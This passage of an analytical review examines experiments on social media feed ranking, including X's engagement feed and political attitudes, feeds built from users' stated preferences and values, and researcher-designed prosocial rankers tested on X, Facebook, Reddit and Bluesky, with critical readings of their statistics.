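| Political | 46.5% | 50.2% | +3.9 |
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% | +2.9 |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% | +1.0 |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% | +5.9 |
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% | −15.5 |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% | +9.1 |

The ranked feed strongly favoured popular posts. Its median post had 933 likes, compared with 40 in the chronological feed. Liberal posts outnumbered conservative ones in both feeds, which is unsurprising in a sample with more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans. But ranking boosted conservative posts more than liberal ones.

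The biggest change was in news. More than half of the posts from news organisations disappeared, and posts from entertainment accounts and activists took much of their place. In Stieler's *Elon Musk's Opinion Machine*, Möller calls this demotion especially problematic because people saw less material that journalists had checked and put in context. It also makes the main result harder to explain, because the experiment changed everything at once. People's opinions may have shifted because they saw more conservative activists, less news, or both.

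It is unclear from the data why ranking favoured conservative posts. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, told Science Media Centre Spain that the algorithm promotes engaging political content, which in this setting happened to be more conservative. He argues that the same kind of ranking could push the other way in a country where other voices draw more reactions. Timothy Graham, a communication researcher at Queensland University of Technology, cites a 2022 study showing that Twitter already amplified the mainstream right more than the left in six of seven countries before Elon Musk bought it. That makes engagement ranking a plausible cause, but it does not rule out a deliberate tilt after Musk took over, more than six months before the experiment began.

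The feed has also changed since 2023. Graham and a colleague found that views of Musk's posts rose 138% after he endorsed Trump in July 2024, far more than those of other prominent accounts. *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* (Petrova, 2026) describes a later study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which found that X's ranking favours posts that conflict with users' stated values, perhaps because users reply to argue with them. The direction and size of the 2023 effect may therefore not hold for X today, let alone for other platforms. X could also have changed its ranking during the trial, as Meta did in 2020.

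### How a follow can outlast the algorithm

Gauthier and colleagues propose that the ranked feed has a lasting effect by changing whom people follow. Suppose a woman on the chronological feed follows 100 accounts that each post twice a day. She switches to the ranked feed, which shows her posts from activists she has never heard of, and she follows five who each post 20 times a day. If she later returns to the chronological feed, those five accounts supply 100 of its 300 daily posts, even though the algorithm no longer selects what she sees.

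The researchers collected the lists of accounts that 2,387 participants followed, and these data fit the first half of this explanation. People who switched to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative accounts (by 0.17 standard deviations), including conservative activists (by 0.18). They did not become more likely to follow liberal accounts or news outlets. Among people who started on the ranked feed, switching it off did not significantly change the types of account they followed.

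To check whether new follows altered what people would see without ranking, the researchers compared the chronological feeds of people who had switched to ranking with those of people who had never switched. The extension had saved the "Following" tab even for people assigned to "For you". Ranking does not order or add posts in that tab, so any difference between the groups there must come from whom they follow. Conservative accounts supplied roughly 24% of posts in the feeds of people who had switched and 15% in the feeds of those who had not, a difference of 9.0 percentage points, or 60%. The share of posts by conservative activists was 6.1 points higher among those who had switched. Before the experiment, the two groups' chronological feeds had shown no such difference.

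This is the most direct evidence for the mechanism, but only 599 participants ran the extension at the end. If a quarter of them had started on the chronological feed, as in the full sample, the comparison uses about 150 people. The confidence interval for the 9-point difference runs from 2.6 to 15.5.

The claim that the effect survives a return to the chronological feed is inferred from different groups of people. The researchers did not move any chronological users to the ranked feed and then back. Graham writes that the new following patterns endured after users switched back, which goes further than the design allows. The experiment shows that new users of the ranked feed followed different accounts, and that long-standing users did not change the types of account they followed when they left it. Widmer more carefully calls the mechanism "proposed".

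Opinions can also persist without reinforcement from a feed, and seven weeks may be too short for a view such as distrust of Zelensky to fade. The experiment did not separate this possibility from the effect of new follows. Either would explain why switching ranking off had so little effect on political attitudes, as in the Meta trial.

Costa asks in *Does X's Algorithm Push Politics to the Right?* what could happen over a few years if seven weeks can shift opinions. The shift may level off quickly, since after seven weeks people new to the ranked feed gave about the same answers as people who were already using it when the experiment began. This is weak evidence, because the two groups may have had different opinions for other reasons.

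### Are the two kinds of user alike?

Random assignment made the groups within each experiment comparable, but the participants in the two experiments differed. People who started on the chronological feed had sought it out. They were slightly older than those who started on the ranked feed and more likely to be white, and more of them had a college education (63% versus 56%). They also used X more often and were more likely to use it for serious news.

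Given these differences, the asymmetry could instead arise because people who choose a chronological feed react more strongly to a change in what they see. Gauthier and colleagues tested this by reweighting each group to match the other's measured characteristics, and the results held. They also used those characteristics to predict who would have started on the chronological feed. Actual chronological users responded differently from other users, but people predicted to be chronological users did not.

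Neither test can account for traits the surveys did not measure, such as a desire for control, as the researchers acknowledge. Laspra raises the same concern about personality and strong political leanings. The evidence that turning the algorithm on changed opinions in the group that experienced it is therefore stronger than the evidence about why turning it off had no effect in the other group. A trial that moved the same people onto the ranked feed and then off again, and followed them for months, would do much to settle the question.

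The chronological group was probably not new to ranking either. The ranked feed was the default, and Twitter had introduced it in 2016, so many of these people must have used it before opting out. Gauthier and colleagues describe their result as an effect of "initial exposure", but such users were returning to a feed they had used before.

### What a follow says about a preference

A follow is a deliberate choice, so it is closer to a stated preference than to a revealed one. But in the X experiment, random assignment to a ranked feed changed whom people chose to follow, so a chronological feed built from follows can reflect the algorithm's influence as well as what people asked for.

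The same applies to a platform that uses follows as a preference signal. Suppose X had trained a new ranking model in September 2023 on the follow lists of people who had switched to the ranked feed. Those lists would have included more accounts of conservative activists than if the same people had stayed on the chronological feed. The new model would then have shown them more posts from such accounts, even though the extra follows were partly a result of the old model's recommendations. The experiment did not test a second round of training, but it provides evidence for the first step, in which ranking changes the choices that a platform later records.

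A preference acquired through a feed can still be genuine, as can a taste for music discovered on the radio or a political view picked up from friends. The ranked feed may have introduced conservative users to activists they would have followed years earlier had they known of them. A follow list looks the same whether the feed helped a person find something she already wanted or changed what she wanted. But opinions on Ukraine and the Trump investigations also moved, which suggests that the feed did more than help people find accounts they already agreed with. The researchers did not ask participants whether they endorsed the change, and it would be hard to know whether to trust their answer from before the seven weeks or from after.

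Platforms can measure how far their own ranking has altered a signal by keeping a random group of users off a new ranking system and comparing whom those users follow with whom everyone else follows, as the researchers did on a small scale. This comparison would still miss any change in what people post. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people who post learn from the ranking which messages spread, and that this gradually changes what is available to everyone.

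## Ranking posts by what users say they want to see

A follow list shows which accounts a person chose, but not which of their posts she wants to read, so researchers have to ask about the posts themselves. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked 806 Twitter users in February 2023. Overall, the users wanted the posts in their ranked feeds slightly more than those in their chronological feeds, but for political posts they preferred the ones in their chronological feeds.

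### How the audit compared two feeds

The participants were U.S. adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week. Each installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets in the ranked feed while hiding the page, so nobody saw them before the survey. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from the person's chronological feed. The survey showed both sets in random order, which made it hard to guess which feed a tweet came from. People could take part up to four times, and the final data cover 1,730 pairs of feeds.

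For each tweet, participants rated how angry, sad, anxious and happy the author seemed and how the tweet made them feel. If they considered it political, they also said which way it leaned, whether it attacked the other side, and whether it made them think better or worse of either side. Finally, they answered "yes", "no" or "indifferent" when asked whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. That answer is a stated preference, but close to an in-the-moment rating.

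Tweets in the ranked feed expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations. This sounds larger than it is, because the standard deviation here describes how much people's ten-tweet averages differ, and averages vary less than single ratings. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in an earlier version of the paper with a long supplement, also give plain percentages:

| Share of tweets | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
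|---|---|---|
| Express some anger | 18% | 26% |
| Express some anger (political tweets) | 52% | 62% |
| Attack the other side (political tweets) | 37% | 44% |
| Reader wants more like it | 63% | 65% |
| Reader wants more like it (political tweets) | 60% | 56% |
| Reader does not want more like it (political tweets) | 16% | 22% |

Ranked tweets also left people feeling worse about the other political side, by 0.17 standard deviations. The Facebook and X trials found no change in affective polarization, but they measured it weeks into the experiment, while the audit measured feelings immediately after each tweet. Tweets may irritate people briefly without changing their feelings in the long run.

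Twitter's own randomised tests had shown that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed. People's stated preferences also favoured ranking overall, but only slightly (by 0.06 standard deviations), and their answers about political tweets went against it (by 0.18). They said they wanted to see nearly two thirds of the engagement-ranked feed.

Participants may have rejected some of the extra political tweets because they disagreed with the politics, rather than because the tweets were angry. About 77% of the participants leaned left, and ranking raised the share of right-leaning tweets among the political tweets they saw from 8% to 16%.

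The audit may also have tested more than engagement ranking. Elon Musk's tweets appeared 1,387 times in the ranked samples (about 8% of ranked tweets) and 151 times in the chronological ones. During the study, the newsletter *Platformer* reported that Twitter had added code to boost Musk's tweets, which Musk denied.

### A timeline built from the answers

Milli and colleagues then used the answers to build a third timeline for each person. They gave each of the roughly twenty collected tweets 1 point for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten with the highest scores, breaking ties at random. The supplement allows a comparison of all three:

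| Average over all tweets | Chronological | Ranked | Stated preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author (0 to 4) | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Anger felt by the reader (0 to 4) | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Happiness felt by the reader (0 to 4) | 0.94 | 1.03 | 1.25 |
| Share attacking the other political side | 8.5% | 11.6% | 9.3% |
| Reader's feeling towards the other side (−2 to 2) | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.13 |
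| Reader wants more like it (−1 to 1) | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.89 |

The result in the last row follows from how the researchers built the timeline. The other rows show that the timeline removed about three quarters of the anger and hostility that ranking had added, though it still contained slightly more anger than the chronological feed.

Much of that reduction came from the mix of candidate tweets rather than from people's preferences. Half of the candidates came from the calmer chronological feed, so ten tweets picked at random from the pool would have had an anger score of roughly 0.45, about midway between the two feeds. Ranking by people's answers lowered the score to 0.40. By this rough calculation, the answers account for only about a third of the fall in both anger and hostility. They had a much larger effect on happiness, where a random pick would have scored about 0.99 and the stated-preference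 timeline scored 1.25.

The answers also did little to rank the tweets. The two feeds shared 2.35 tweets on average, leaving about 18 different ones, and people wanted roughly 11 of those. So for a typical user, the method discarded the unwanted tweets and picked almost at random among the rest. A yes-or-no question is useful for removing posts but provides little information about how to order the wanted ones.

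The timeline also favoured the reader's own side. It contained fewer political tweets from the other side than either existing feed, and it was less hostile almost entirely because it dropped tweets that attacked the reader's side. Tweets attacking the other side made up 33% of political tweets, compared with 34% in the ranked feed. Readers' feelings towards the other side were not significantly better than with the ranked feed. People objected to hostility mostly when it was aimed at their own side, so a feed that gives them what they ask for may reinforce what they already think.

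This result may not hold for every kind of group. Milli and colleagues contrast it with research on Facebook by Agan and colleagues, in which ranking by stated preferences reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group. The difference may arise because people favour their own race or religion more reflexively than they favour their own party.

The researchers also tested a variant that took half a point off any tweet attacking the other side. The deduction was too small to put a tweet the reader was indifferent to above one she wanted, so it only changed the order of equally wanted tweets. The variant cut attacks on the reader's opponents to 17% of political tweets and satisfied stated preferences just as well. Many people seem to accept hostile posts but not particularly need them, at least when there are enough other posts they want.

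Participants never used the third timeline. The researchers made it by re-sorting tweets that participants had already read and rated, so the results cannot show whether people would have used such a feed less, grown bored with it or come back more often. A platform would also choose from a far larger pool of posts, using predicted answers instead of real ones. That pool might contain civil posts from the other side that people would welcome. Such posts were perhaps rare among the twenty tweets, half of which were picked for engagement.

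### Recommending what people ideally want to read

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) showed each person only one article, selected using stated preferences. They distinguish what a person actually wants to read from what she would ideally want to read. For example, someone may be drawn to a sensational opinion piece but wish she preferred careful reporting.

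The researchers first showed 898 people 52 social media posts linking to news articles. For each article, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they actually wanted to read it and how much they ideally would want to. The researchers chose ten articles on which the two ratings tended to differ widely, then trained models to predict both ratings for those ten. The models used participants' answers about how likely they were to read each of the other 42 articles now or save it for later.

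In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants rated the 42 posts and received a recommendation for one of the ten articles. Each person randomly received the article one model predicted she would actually want most, the article another model predicted she would ideally want most, or one picked at random. Both kinds of tailored recommendation did better than random ones on every measure. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models would have picked different articles. A typical pair was an article about a salacious paternity scandal and one with personal finance tips.

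| Outcome | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (1 to 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it (1 to 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent (1 to 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their interests at heart (1 to 7) | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again (1 to 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |
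| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

Everyone read the recommended article, so the ratings include those of people who had chosen not to read it. The pattern was the same among people who had chosen to read it.

Readers enjoyed scandal more but found finance tips more worthwhile. Khambatta and colleagues conclude, as their title says, that ideal recommendations made people better off, but that conclusion depends on weighting a feeling of benefit more heavily than enjoyment. Readers also gave their ratings minutes after the article, and nobody checked whether they later managed their money better.

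The models behind both the "actual" and "ideal" recommendations learned from answers to survey questions, not from clicks or reading time, so the experiment did not compare stated with revealed preferences. It is better evidence about how to word the question. Asking people what they want led to different recommendations than asking what they would ideally want, so a company that collects "stated preferences" has to decide which of the two it means.

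Checks on the first group of participants also suggest that the "actual" model was a weak stand-in for a commercial algorithm. Where the two models disagreed, the actual model's picks scored only 4 points higher than the ideal model's on how much people actually wanted to read them (57 against 52). The ideal model's picks scored 15 points higher on ideal preferences (65 against 50). A platform with years of data on someone's behaviour could probably find much more tempting articles. Switching to ideal preferences would then reduce clicks and enjoyment more than it did in this experiment, and perhaps also do more to make people feel better off.

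### Stated values and X's ranking

Users can also state much more general wishes. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, the study of X's ranking that Petrova described, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 715 American X users in September and October 2024. They asked about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and security, from a scheme by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz.

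A language model trained on human judgements labelled the values expressed in posts from the accounts each person followed. The researchers then estimated how much each value increased the chance of these posts reaching the ranked feed, and compared the resulting order of values with their order of importance to the person. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

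Posts from followed accounts matched people's values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The algorithm's selection from those posts correlated slightly negatively with those values, at −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive. Both groups overestimated how well the feed matched their values.

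Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. People liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but which posts they replied to had almost no relation to their values, and Democrats were slightly more likely to reply to posts that went against theirs (−0.07). In 2023, X's formula weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. A user who argues with posts she dislikes may therefore be shown more of them and keep arguing.

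The evidence for this loop is limited. The analysis of people's own behaviour covers 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people over 24 hours. Replies made up 6.8% of engagement, which would be about 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues say the explanation still needs a causal test. A simpler explanation is also possible. X promoted posts about security, tradition and following rules, and demoted posts about caring. If it did so for everyone, the feed would clash with the values of people who put caring first, whether or not they replied to anything.

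Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), an article from the institute that helped fund the research, makes two claims that the data don't support. It reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but likes and reposts in the paper show the opposite. It also describes a feed that drifts further from users' values as the algorithm gets better at reading their behaviour, but the study covered only one period and cannot show change over time.

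People may also want to see posts that don't match their values. A person who values caring above security may still want news of a burglary on her street. The audit used questions about particular tweets and found that people wanted most of what ranking gave them. This study used questions about principles and found a mild conflict. Both findings can be true, and a platform that ranked by principles alone might miss a good deal that people want to read.

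Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, found that feeds ranked by the weights users gave to their values differed substantially from engagement-driven ones. Epstein warned in the Stanford HAI article that such re-ranking might do little more than echo personal tastes, much as the audit's third timeline favoured the reader's own side.

### Feeds that young adults put together

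Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, asked 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 to build a whole feed by hand. They had used a survey to select people whose reactions to posts differed from what they said they wanted to see. Each person had a minute to scroll through eight posts and react as usual, then divided ten coins among eight similar posts to show how much of each kind they wanted in an ideal feed. Those who reacted to a post from a low-quality source but gave that kind of post at most one coin counted as having a gap.

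It is easy to show a gap on that test. Someone who spread ten coins as evenly as possible over eight posts would give six of them one coin each, so a person with no strong preferences could show a gap by tapping on a single dubious post. By the paper's count, 34 of the 38 eligible people had a gap. The researchers excluded the other four because they wanted to study how people explain a gap, so the 20 interviews can't be used to estimate how common it is.

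In the interviews, participants chose one of three fictional young people (a liberal activist, an undecided "free thinker" or a young conservative) and said which values should guide that person's feed. They then ranked posts from a set of 15, discarding any they thought unsuitable. The researchers compared these rankings with one based on each post's total engagement on Facebook.

The hand-made feeds resembled the engagement ranking less than randomly ordered feeds did. A random order matches the engagement ranking only by chance, so participants must have tended to put popular posts low or leave them out. They preferred reliable sources near the top, while the engagement ranking favoured provocative posts and memes.

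Unlike the third timeline in the audit, these feeds mixed the two political sides about as much as the engagement ranking did. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that stated preferences need not create echo chambers. But the participants were choosing for an imaginary student, from a set the researchers had deliberately balanced. One participant put Fox News next to CNN so that the reader would not get only one kind of content. People may choose a more balanced feed for someone else than they would for themselves.

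The comparison feed also reflected what was popular with Facebook users in general, not what these 20 people clicked on. The result therefore shows that they thought a good feed should look very different from a popular one. However, four participants produced a feed close to the engagement ranking. Two did so on purpose, reasoning like a company that wants to hold people's attention. The other two wanted a trustworthy feed but did not know which sources were reliable, a problem for any system that relies on users to pick out accurate news.

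### Do people just say what sounds good?

All of this research depends on what people say, and people often give answers that make them look good, which researchers call social desirability bias. Milli and colleagues note that economists have usually trusted behaviour over survey answers, partly because the answers may not predict what people do and partly because participants may say what they think the researcher wants to hear. If someone asks for science and fact-checking only because she would be embarrassed to ask for gossip, a feed based on her answers will serve her badly.

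The audit contains some evidence against the simplest version of this objection. Participants accepted partisan attacks on their opponents about as often as the ranked feed supplied them, whereas people who wanted to seem high-minded should have rejected such attacks. Participants also slightly preferred ranked tweets to chronological ones, which would be unexpected if they were eager to condemn the algorithm.

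General questions may be less reliable than questions about particular posts. Milli and colleagues cite research by Rathje and colleagues in which American adults said that platforms should not amplify hostile or divisive content. People were much more tolerant when asked about particular tweets, provided the hostility was aimed at the other side. A platform that relied on the general answer would remove posts that its users say they want when they see them.

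The strongest reply comes from Epstein and colleagues, who compared people's survey answers with their behaviour outside the survey. If people had stated values only for show, those values should not have matched the accounts they followed or the posts they liked. Follows and reposts are public, so they could also be for show. Likes are harder to dismiss as show because X had hidden them from everyone but the post's author in June 2024, and they too correlated with stated values (0.25 for Democrats and 0.22 for Republicans). These correlations are modest, so stated values are informative but far from a complete guide to what people like.

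Khambatta and colleagues' results are less helpful. Asking what someone would *ideally* read invites a respectable answer, and so does asking whether an article about personal finance left her better off, so the same bias could raise both answers. Participants did admit to enjoying the scandal more, so they were not hiding every unflattering taste. A sceptic would still predict the 12-point fall in clicks. Making participants pay could have been a tougher test, but none of them had to.

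Of the four studies, Kim and colleagues' does the least to answer the objection. They tried to reduce the bias by having participants design a feed for an invented person, so that participants didn't have to defend their own habits. But participants still had to explain every choice to a researcher on a video call, after naming the values they meant to follow.

Social scientists have long debated how much this bias affects online surveys. *Social Desirability Bias In Online Surveys*, which reports experiments in the United States and Denmark, argues that the most promising way to measure it is to introduce a manipulation at the very start of the survey and track its effect across many questions. A feed study could do this by telling half the participants beforehand that most people enjoy gossip and angry arguments. If those participants then asked for much more of both than the others did,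 the others were probably understating how much they wanted.

A flattering answer can still be true. A person who says she wants less gossip may be trying to impress a researcher, or she may mean it and fail to live up to it. In the two-selves model, her answer is misleading only in the first case, because in the second it tells the platform what her reflective self wants. Researchers cannot tell the two cases apart from her clicks, since she clicks on gossip in both. They might be able to with a longer trial in which people used a feed ranked by their own answers for several weeks and then had to give something up, such as part of their payment, to keep it.

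## Feeds ranked by goals that researchers chose

In four recent trials, most of them around the 2024 US presidential election, researchers decided what a better feed would contain instead of relying on users' clicks or requests. They chose goals such as less hostility between parties, fewer posts from extreme users or more news. They measured how much people used the platforms, how they felt, and what they thought of their political opponents. These outcomes did not move together. For example, one feed made people slightly less polarized but also made them report a worse experience.

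### How the researchers changed the feeds

Three of the trials used a browser extension, which needs no help from the platform. When a participant opens X, for example, the extension intercepts the posts X sends, scores them with a classifier, and reorders them or hides some. The extension works only in a desktop browser, so participants who opened the platform on a phone saw the usual feed.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans on X. A language model flagged political posts that had at least four of eight features, including hostility towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. For a week, a browser extension moved flagged posts down the feeds of one group and added more of them to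 the feeds of another. Each group had its own control group.

In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, a University of Warwick working paper, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to hide toxic posts and comments altogether. "Toxic" means rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone leave a discussion. Google's Perspective classifier estimates what fraction of human raters would call a text toxic, and the extension hid any text with an estimate above 0.33. The trial followed 664 users of Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks. One control group kept the normal feed, and for another the extension hid a similar share of posts at random.

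In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger trial, with 9,386 participants on the same three platforms from September 2024 to February 2025. They invited other researchers to submit ranking algorithms, or rankers, and a panel of experts judged the entries. The team tested three of the entries and two rankers of its own. Several of the five promoted "bridging" content, meaning posts that appeal to people on both sides of a divide.

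- *Uprank Bridging* moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* also moved down insults, moral outrage and attacks on groups.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of the feed, mainly with posts that defy political stereotypes, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democrat.
- *Diverse Approval* replaced posts on political and social issues with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to find valuable.
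- *Add News* inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets across the political spectrum, up to 15% of the feed.

The fourth trial took place on Bluesky, a network resembling X that lets anyone build a feed for others to use. This allowed Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026) to build every feed they compared in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*. They randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans who already used Bluesky to one of three feeds for eight weeks. The first was chronological. The second, an engagement feed, favoured posts that were popular across the network or resembled posts the person had engaged with before.

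The third, which the team called "diversified extremity", started from the engagement ranking but reordered the political posts. It first moved down posts by "super-posters" (accounts that posted more than five times in a day), then moved down toxic posts, and finally moved up constructive ones, according to Nature's *Peer Review File*, which contains the referees' reports and the team's replies.

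### Hostility and perceptions of hostility

On Bluesky, the engagement feed contained roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election and nearly 80% more after it, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports a 57.3% increase in political posts after the election, so the 80% probably refers to outrage.

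The diversified feed showed less outrage and toxicity than the engagement feed, but it also showed slightly less constructive content, even though its rules promoted it. In their replies to the referees, Brady and colleagues offered two explanations. First, about 10% of the constructive posts also expressed outrage, and engagement ranking favoured these posts. Second, super-posters wrote more constructive and more toxic posts than other users, so demoting super-posters removed some of both.

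People with the engagement feed overestimated how much the parties disliked each other. They also misjudged how acceptable other users found toxic posts, but the university's two accounts differ on the direction. Kellogg Insight reports that they underestimated others' tolerance of toxicity, while Northwestern University quotes Brady as saying the opposite. The first version is more plausible, because the researchers had expected people who saw more toxicity to think it more acceptable, and both accounts describe the result as a surprise. It also fits Brady's explanation that toxic posts often start fights, and a reader who sees the fights may conclude that the network disapproves. The diversified feed made people's judgements about toxic posts more accurate.

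The Bluesky team first planned to use participants' own hostility as a main outcome. A referee warned that about 530 people per feed would be too few to detect an effect, and the team used perceptions of hostility instead.

Piccardi and colleagues measured participants' feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Ranking hostile posts lower made participants 2.11 points warmer (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and adding hostile posts made them 2.48 points colder (0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals come close to zero, but the two experiments had separate control groups and found opposite effects, as we would expect if the posts were the cause. About three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so it is unlikely that many were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

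In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the five rankers together reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations (p < 0.05). This is modest evidence, because affective polarization was one of ten primary outcomes. All five estimates point the same way, but they share a control group, so a chance change in that group would shift all five together.

The gap in warmth between the two parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees, with an implied confidence interval that just includes zero. Stray and colleagues equate this to two and a half years of the long-run rise in American polarization. The effect on the whole index was 0.027 standard deviations, which equals only about one year at the rate Cunningham used for the Meta trial, roughly 0.03 standard deviations a year.

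The researchers also compare their 1.5 degrees with Piccardi's 2.1, but Piccardi's figure covers only the change in warmth towards the other party, while theirs also includes the change in warmth towards people's own party. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, people seem to have become slightly warmer towards the other party (0.025 standard deviations) and slightly cooler towards their own (0.028), though neither change is significant by itself. If about half of the 1.5 degrees came from each, warmth towards the other party rose by only 0.7 or 0.8 degrees.

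These rankers reduced polarization, while a chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram did not. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team's own blog post, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, suggests that this is because the Meta studies tested the wrong algorithms. That may be so, but the Meta trial also could not reliably detect an effect as small as 0.027.

Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranker for everyone. The ranker would then reach phones, users who became less polarized would share less polarizing posts, and politicians and journalists might write differently to suit the new ranking. The first point follows from the experiment's design, since the extension did not affect a large part of people's use, while the other two are plausible but untested. All three could also increase any harm the rankers do.

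### Time on the platforms

In the trial's main results, active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook (roughly 7%) and 0.20 on Reddit (roughly 11%), and rose by 0.32 on X (roughly 11%). These small changes in minutes are large in percentage terms because participants spent only a few minutes a day on each site in the desktop browser.

Stray and colleagues present these figures as the average effect of all five rankers, but they are almost identical to the estimates for the two *Uprank Bridging* rankers alone. This is probably because the statistical model compares treated people with controls who have the same start date, and the researchers gave most of the control group the early-September start date of the two bridging rankers. The other three rankers started about a month later, so they had hardly any controls in this calculation. A simple average of the five separate estimates is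 smaller: −0.29 minutes on Facebook, −0.12 on Reddit and +0.13 on X.

The table shows each ranker's effects. Time is in minutes a day, the last two columns are in standard deviations, and bold marks results with p < 0.05.

| Ranker | Facebook | Reddit | X | Reported experience | Polarization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.30 | −0.19 | +0.15 | −0.025 | −0.015 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | **−0.37** | **−0.22** | **+0.48** | −0.016 | **−0.042** |
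| Challenging Stereotypes | **−0.46** | −0.14 | **+0.36** | **−0.064** | −0.020 |
| Diverse Approval | +0.06 | +0.01 | **−0.51** | −0.010 | −0.011 |
| Add News | **−0.38** | −0.04 | +0.19 | **−0.068** | **−0.044** |

The researchers don't know why time spent rose on X and fell elsewhere, or why *Diverse Approval* had the opposite effect on X. They argue that at least some platforms could benefit society without losing business. If X's own ranking already maximized the time users spent there, no outsider could have increased it by reordering posts.

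This is a fair inference about time on X in a desktop browser, but it doesn't show that X would make more money. Some of the extra minutes may have come from the other two sites, since total time across the three fell slightly for the bridging rankers (by 0.19 minutes, not significant at the 5% level). Longer use also doesn't necessarily mean a better feed, as Facebook's 2018 test suggested.

The two other trials that report engagement found no significant change, but neither could rule out a drop in engagement large enough to matter to a company. In the trial by Piccardi and colleagues, people who saw fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96% in the control group. The trial was too small to distinguish this drop of about a sixth from chance.

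On Bluesky, the three feeds led to no significant differences in what people posted, liked or shared. The team later calculated that, for most kinds of political and emotional content, its data ruled out only falls in engagement of more than about 50 to 70% and rises of more than about 100 to 175%. The study required participants to log in twice a day and to post, like, share or comment at least three times a week. Brady told Kellogg Insight that people did not leave the new feed out of boredom, but participants who got bored had to keep logging in or leave the study.

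### Experience and mental health

Bluesky participants said they enjoyed the platform more with the diversified feed than with the engagement feed, but only after the election. The enjoyment score included whether they intended to keep using Bluesky after the study, which is a stated preference about the platform as a whole. Brady and colleagues treated enjoyment as an exploratory outcome, so another trial should confirm the result before anyone relies on it.

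The Prosocial Ranking Challenge found the opposite. Its surveys asked whether, in the past two weeks, people had made a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, had an experience that affected them negatively, or seen content that was "bad for the world". The combined score fell by an average of 0.038 standard deviations across the rankers (p < 0.01), mostly because of two of them, *Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes*.

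Stray and colleagues suggest that news is often upsetting, that people dislike posts that contradict their preconceptions, and that the two rankers may have removed posts people valued. The last explanation fits poorly, because *Add News* removed nothing and *Diverse Approval* replaced political posts without a significant change in reported experience. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge post adds a more practical reason, that the team had no chance to test the rankers on users and improve them first. *Add News* was originally meant to teach people more about current events, but it had no significant effect on news knowledge.

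Most surprisingly, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that hiding toxic posts raised symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 standard deviations (p = 0.003) and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms by 12.1 percentage points. Hiding posts at random had no such effect, so the harm did not come merely from seeing fewer posts.

Loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations, and the researchers think this is the main reason. A user can learn from a friend's rude post what people around her are arguing about, but the filter hides it. In line with this, the effect was larger for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers, and close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where discussions centre on topics rather than on people who know each other.

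The finding needs a larger replication. With 664 participants, the confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.25. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* also made toxic posts less prominent, in a much larger sample and for longer, and did not change wellbeing (an effect of 0.003, with an interval of about 0.05 either way). Both results could be right, because that study's ranker moved toxic posts down without hiding them, and the study measured good spirits and energy rather than symptoms. Piccardi's participants felt less angry and sad while scrolling when they saw fewer hostile posts, but the difference had disappeared by the final survey. A feed could be more pleasant to read and still leave people lonelier after six weeks.

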